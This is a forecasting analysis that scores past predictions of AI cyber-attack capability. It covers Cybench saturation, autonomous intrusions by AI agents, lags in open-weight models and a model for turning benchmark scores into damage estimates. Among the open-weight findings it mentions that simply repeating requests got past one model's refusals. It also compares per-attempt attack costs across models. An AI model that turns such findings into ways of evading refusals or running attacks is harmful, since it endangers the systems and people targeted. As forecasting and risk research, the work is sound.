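|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC | January 2024 | AI will "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Probably right, but nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AI |
| Pimpale and colleagues | February 2025 | Cybench score reaches 90% in December 2026 (95% interval: April 2026 to April 2029) | Too slow: 100% by April 2026 |
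| Pimpale and colleagues | February 2025 | 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, in January 2026 | Slightly too fast: the best published scores were just over 80% |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | A model nearly as good as the best human hackers by February 2027 | Arguably met five to ten months early |
| NCSC | May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" to 2027 | At least partly overtaken in July 2026 |
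| NCSC | May 2025 | AI "highly likely" to increase attacks by improving existing methods, not creating new kinds | Right so far |
| NCSC | May 2025 | Time from disclosure to exploitation "almost certainly" falls further | Probably right, but the size of the fall depends on the source |
| Whitehouse | 2025 | AI finds more weaknesses than people can deal with | Right for many open-source projects |
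| OpenAI | Late 2025 | Rapid gains continue, and new models may reach High | Right, then exceeded: Astra was rated Critical by September 2026 |
| Koch | 2026 | Criminals package AI agents into services that let more attackers run multi-step campaigns, in 18–36 months | Partly met within months |
| AISI | 2026 | No model released in 2026 solves Zero Energy | Wrong: two did |

The Cybench forecast is the easiest to score because it gave a number, a date and an interval. Its curve implied a best score of about 75% in April 2026. The actual best score was 100%, which is 25 points higher and more than twice the method's typical error in the earlier trials. The best score reached 90% at the very start of the forecast interval or before it. The interval allowed far more for delay than for early progress, running from eight months before the central date to 28 months after it.

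Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might underestimate progress, and the reason they gave is the most likely one. Almost all their data came from models that improved mainly through more initial training, just as companies were starting to train models to reason at length before answering. But the same warning applied to their software forecast, which was a little too high, so the change in training can't be the whole explanation. Unusually fast progress in cybersecurity may also have contributed.

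The NCSC's forecast about automated attacks is harder to judge. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a person directing the intrusion step by step. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) counts this as the first time a model completed every stage of an attack on a real network by itself. Booz Allen consults for the US government, and the same document urges the government to speed up its work on AI attack and defence, so the firm has a reason to call the breach a historic threshold.

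Deliberate attackers have mostly not handed whole attacks over to AI. *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that researchers found AI being used to identify flaws, generate commands and carry out parts of intrusions. Attackers who use AI at each stage may still choose the targets and make the important decisions themselves, as the NCSC expected when it wrote that skilled people would "need to remain in the loop".

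Even if the Hugging Face breach counts, the NCSC had allowed for it. Its assessment warned that "technical surprise is likely", and about three in ten events that a good forecaster calls "unlikely" should happen. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If the event happens, a forecast of 30% scores 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50% but much better than the 0.90 for a forecast of 5%.

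AISI's forecast was more clearly wrong, although the misconfigured router and disabled Windows protections made the range easier than its forecasters had assumed. Astra might still have solved the intended version. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that progress in 2026 was faster than AISI forecast, even though the institute kept raising its forecasts during the year. Repeated underestimates are worse than a single bad guess, because forecasters who adjust correctly should sometimes overestimate.

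*AI 2027* did well on this point, but how well depends on what counts as "a little worse" than the best hackers. If Mythos Preview qualifies, the milestone arrived ten months earlier than predicted, and Anthropic also withheld that model from general release. If only Astra qualifies, it arrived five months early. Under a strict reading neither may qualify, since Astra solved none of the Elite challenges on FrontierCyber.

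### Whether the errors share a direction

Most of the forecasts that were wrong about AI capability underestimated how fast it would improve. This also happened outside cybersecurity, in a well-known 2021 exercise where the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters to predict AI test scores. They expected the best model to solve about 13% of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by mid-2022, but it solved about 50%.

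One reason to be cautious about moving every forecast earlier is that the press covers some forecasting mistakes more than others. AISI expected the Zero Energy range to remain unbeaten until January, and this prediction became widely known because two models beat the range before then. Few people would have heard of the prediction if it had been correct.

Suppose forecasters make 100 predictions, half of them too slow and half too fast. If journalists report 40% of the slow ones and 10% of the fast ones, readers see 20 slow ones and 5 fast ones. They would conclude that 80% of wrong predictions were too slow, although the forecasters had no bias.

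This can't explain the whole pattern. Pimpale and colleagues published their numbers in advance, and their method would also have drawn attention if its forecasts had been too fast. Steinhardt chose the questions before anyone knew the answers, which is much safer than collecting memorable mistakes afterwards. But the table above is a small and uneven sample that includes few of the many predictions companies and consultants make each year, and some forecasts of disaster that never came true have probably been forgotten.

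The misses also aren't independent, because reasoning models and the jump in April 2026 affected nearly every capability forecast at once. If the seven-month lead that Epoch AI estimated for Mythos Preview was a one-time gain, forecasters who missed it would all have been about seven months too slow in 2026, and a forecast that starts from the new level would need no further correction. If such gains keep coming, forecasters should also allow for the next one.

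Forecasts about harm show a less clear pattern. Whitehouse was right about the backlog of flaws, and Koch's 36-month outlook was, if anything, too slow, since attackers were using free agent frameworks within months. But the number of nationally significant incidents the NCSC recorded fell in the year to August 2026, so a forecast that it would rise with the models' abilities would have been wrong, at least for that year.

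### When open-weight models may match Astra

The most important unresolved forecast is about open-weight models. In December 2026, according to Help Net Security, the NCSC's Peter Haigh said that models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's would probably become openly available during 2027. He based this on open models being four to six months behind the best closed ones. AISI's published estimate of that lag is four to seven months.

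AISI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by matching an open model to the closed model that performs most like it, then counting the months between their releases. It compared models on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and on its simulated networks. The best open model in July was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On the short tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. On the simulated networks, it was closer to Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind.

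The four-to-seven-month lag is for the best open model, and other open models can be further behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had never been the leading cyber model. AISI gives less weight to networks like The Last Ones because it has only a few of them, but they may be more relevant to a forecast about Astra because its most striking results came from long attacks.

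The best open model in AISI's July results matched only models that came before Mythos Preview. These results don't support Uren's (2026) claim a month earlier, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely available models had closed the gap.

AISI also says its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. The lag was measured while closed models were on their old trend. If open models stay on that trend, they will need the usual four to seven months plus the seven months by which Mythos Preview was ahead. Counting from Astra's release on 3 September 2026, and assuming that Astra was still about as far above the old trend, the possible dates are:

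| Assumption | When an open-weight model matches GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| The lag stays at 4–7 months | January to April 2027 |
| The lag returns to 6–10 months | March to July 2027 |
| The lag is 4–7 months, and open models take 7 more to make up the jump | August to November 2027 |

All three rows fall within 2027, so Haigh's forecast is more cautious than it looks. A probability of around 80% seems reasonable for this forecast. It could fail if the leading open developers stop publishing their best models, if a government restricts them, or if Astra's abilities depend on training that others can't easily copy. It could also be hard to score, because a model might match Astra on short tasks but fail on Zero Energy.

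Mythos Preview provides an earlier test of how far open models lag. If the lag were still four to seven months, an open model should have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. If open models also had to make up the jump, they would match it between March and June 2027. AISI's July comparison was too early to distinguish between these two possibilities.

An open model would give more people access, and its developer couldn't monitor how they use it, ban them or withdraw it. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused requests, but AISI found that repeating them was enough to get past the refusals. An open model may also be cheap. At the developers' own prices, a run of 100 million tokens on one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was much weaker on that test, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts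 with it for the price of one with Opus.

### Other forecasts still open

In its annual review for 2026, the NCSC expects hostile states to attack British infrastructure repeatedly with the help of AI within two years. ITPro reports that the NCSC called this "likely", which means a probability of 55–75% if it used the word in its formal sense. This is the closest thing to an official probability for serious AI-enabled attacks by 2028, but it covers failed attacks as well as successful ones, and it can be scored only if officials say publicly that an attacker used AI.

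Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned at the review's launch of "a real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents, according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*. The warning has no date or probability, so nobody could prove it wrong. A forecaster could easily make it testable by giving the probability that the NCSC will handle more nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2027 than the 204 it handled in the year to August 2025.

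The number of published vulnerabilities was hard to forecast in 2026, even with an official list. Earlier in the year, Help Net Security ran a headline that the annual total was heading towards 66,000, but VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 by mid-November. In June, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) forecast that the workload would stay steady for teams that patch live systems. The rise in exploited flaws since July casts doubt on that forecast, although an increase in VulnCheck's catalogue doesn't necessarily mean more urgent work for every organisation.

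AISI wrote in December that there was "currently no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down", according to The Jakarta Post. This is a weaker claim than a forecast that progress will keep accelerating. Tests of finished models would rarely give early warning of a slowdown, because the first sign of one would be a disappointing next model.

A better question would be whether any model will solve one of FrontierCyber's Elite challenges by the end of 2027. Astra solved none of them in Irregular's September tests. A first success by then seems more likely than not, since success on the Hard challenges more than doubled from one OpenAI model to the next, but a score of zero doesn't show how far away that first success is.

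### How SaferAI turns benchmark scores into damage

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, has tried to connect test results to money lost. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine kinds of attack, ranging from the work of minor criminals to operations by states. For each, the calculation has the form

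expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success comes from breaking the attack into steps and estimating each one, much as in the chain formula.

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $500,000 of damage per success. The expected damage is $20 million a year. Now suppose AI brings in 20% more groups, lets each make 30 attempts, raises the success rate to 3% and increases the damage per success by 10%. The expected damage is then about $59 million, nearly three times as much, although no single factor rose by more than half.

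Murray and colleagues first estimate each factor for a world in which attackers use little or no AI, using threat reports and records of past attacks. An expert in the relevant field reviews each baseline. They then estimate how the factors change as AI gets better at Cybench and at BountyBench, a second security benchmark. Thousands of times, a computer picks a random value for each factor from its estimated range and multiplies the values together, which gives a range for the damage.

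The step from benchmark scores to real attacks relies on expert guesses, because no data set records how many more criminals start attacking companies when models can solve a harder hacking puzzle. For one of the nine kinds of attack, nine security experts estimated such effects separately, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again, a procedure called a Delphi study. For the other eight, language models simulated the experts, and one person checked their answers for implausible values.

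The human experts and the language models agreed fairly well on probabilities, such as the chance that a step succeeds. They differed much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers, where the language models usually predicted smaller increases than the experts did. The experts also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The model's estimates are therefore least certain for the most capable AI, which forecasters most want to know about.

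Multiplying the estimates makes this worse. Suppose each of the four factors could easily be twice or half its estimated value. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the final figure is typically wrong by a factor of about four. If the experts were too optimistic by a factor of two about all four, it is wrong by a factor of 16.

In seven of the nine cases, the model estimated that the AI of the time already increased expected damage. It estimated a further significant increase once AI could reliably solve every task in the two benchmarks. In the model, AI raised both the number of attacks and their chance of success, and did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They published the figures mainly to help experts identify points of disagreement.

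By April 2026 an AI model had scored 100% on Cybench, so SaferAI's estimates that depend on this benchmark have reached the top of their scale. Astra can do far more than solve Cybench, but it can't score above 100%. SaferAI would need to replace Cybench with a harder test and ask the experts for new estimates.

### How far ahead the evidence reaches

The evidence supports fairly confident forecasts of capability about a year ahead. There is perhaps a 95% chance that the best models of December 2027 will be clearly better than GPT-6.2 Astra at writing exploits and at attacking networks that nobody is defending. Companies have several ways to improve their models, including more training, better scaffolds and larger token budgets, and no published test suggests that all of these are nearing their limits.

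The amount of progress is much less certain. With a doubling time between 4.7 and 8 months, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 3 to 6 in a year. Another seven-month jump would raise the top of that range to about 16. Over two years, the same assumptions give a factor of 8 to nearly 100. Forecasters can therefore say little about the end of 2028 except that models will be much better, and even that could be wrong if training costs or government limits slow the leading companies.

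In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues expected AI to score 90% on Cybench in 22 months, and it took at most 14. One case isn't enough to justify moving all forecasts earlier, but it is a good reason for forecasters to leave as much room for early arrival as for delay.

Forecasts of harm warrant less confidence, partly because harm depends on more than capability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warned in *International AI Safety Report* that strong benchmark results do not guarantee reliable performance in practice. Even a reliable model does no damage unless someone chooses to attack, finds a vulnerable target and gets past any defences. Zero Energy had no security team, and the best models' scores on Irregular's evasion tests hardly changed between July and September.

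Exploitation is also harder to measure consistently than model capability. Two laboratories can run the same model on the same benchmark, but Google, VulnCheck and CISA disagree about whether exploitation was rising in the first half of 2026. The accuracy of a forecast that exploited flaws would rise by 50% would therefore depend on whose list was used to check it.

Forecasts of harm can also change the outcome they predict. Haigh told organisations to patch within hours and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, which would include the NCSC's own assessment of May 2025. If enough organisations follow this advice, attacks may do less damage than the NCSC fears, and its warnings will look exaggerated even if they were correct when it gave them.

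The worst attacks are also so rare that several years of records may not show whether AI has made them more likely. Suppose AI doubles the annual chance of a catastrophic attack from 10% to 20%. There would still be a 51% chance of three years without one, compared with 73% at the old rate. If no catastrophe happened by the end of 2029, defenders would therefore have only weak evidence that the risk had not doubled.
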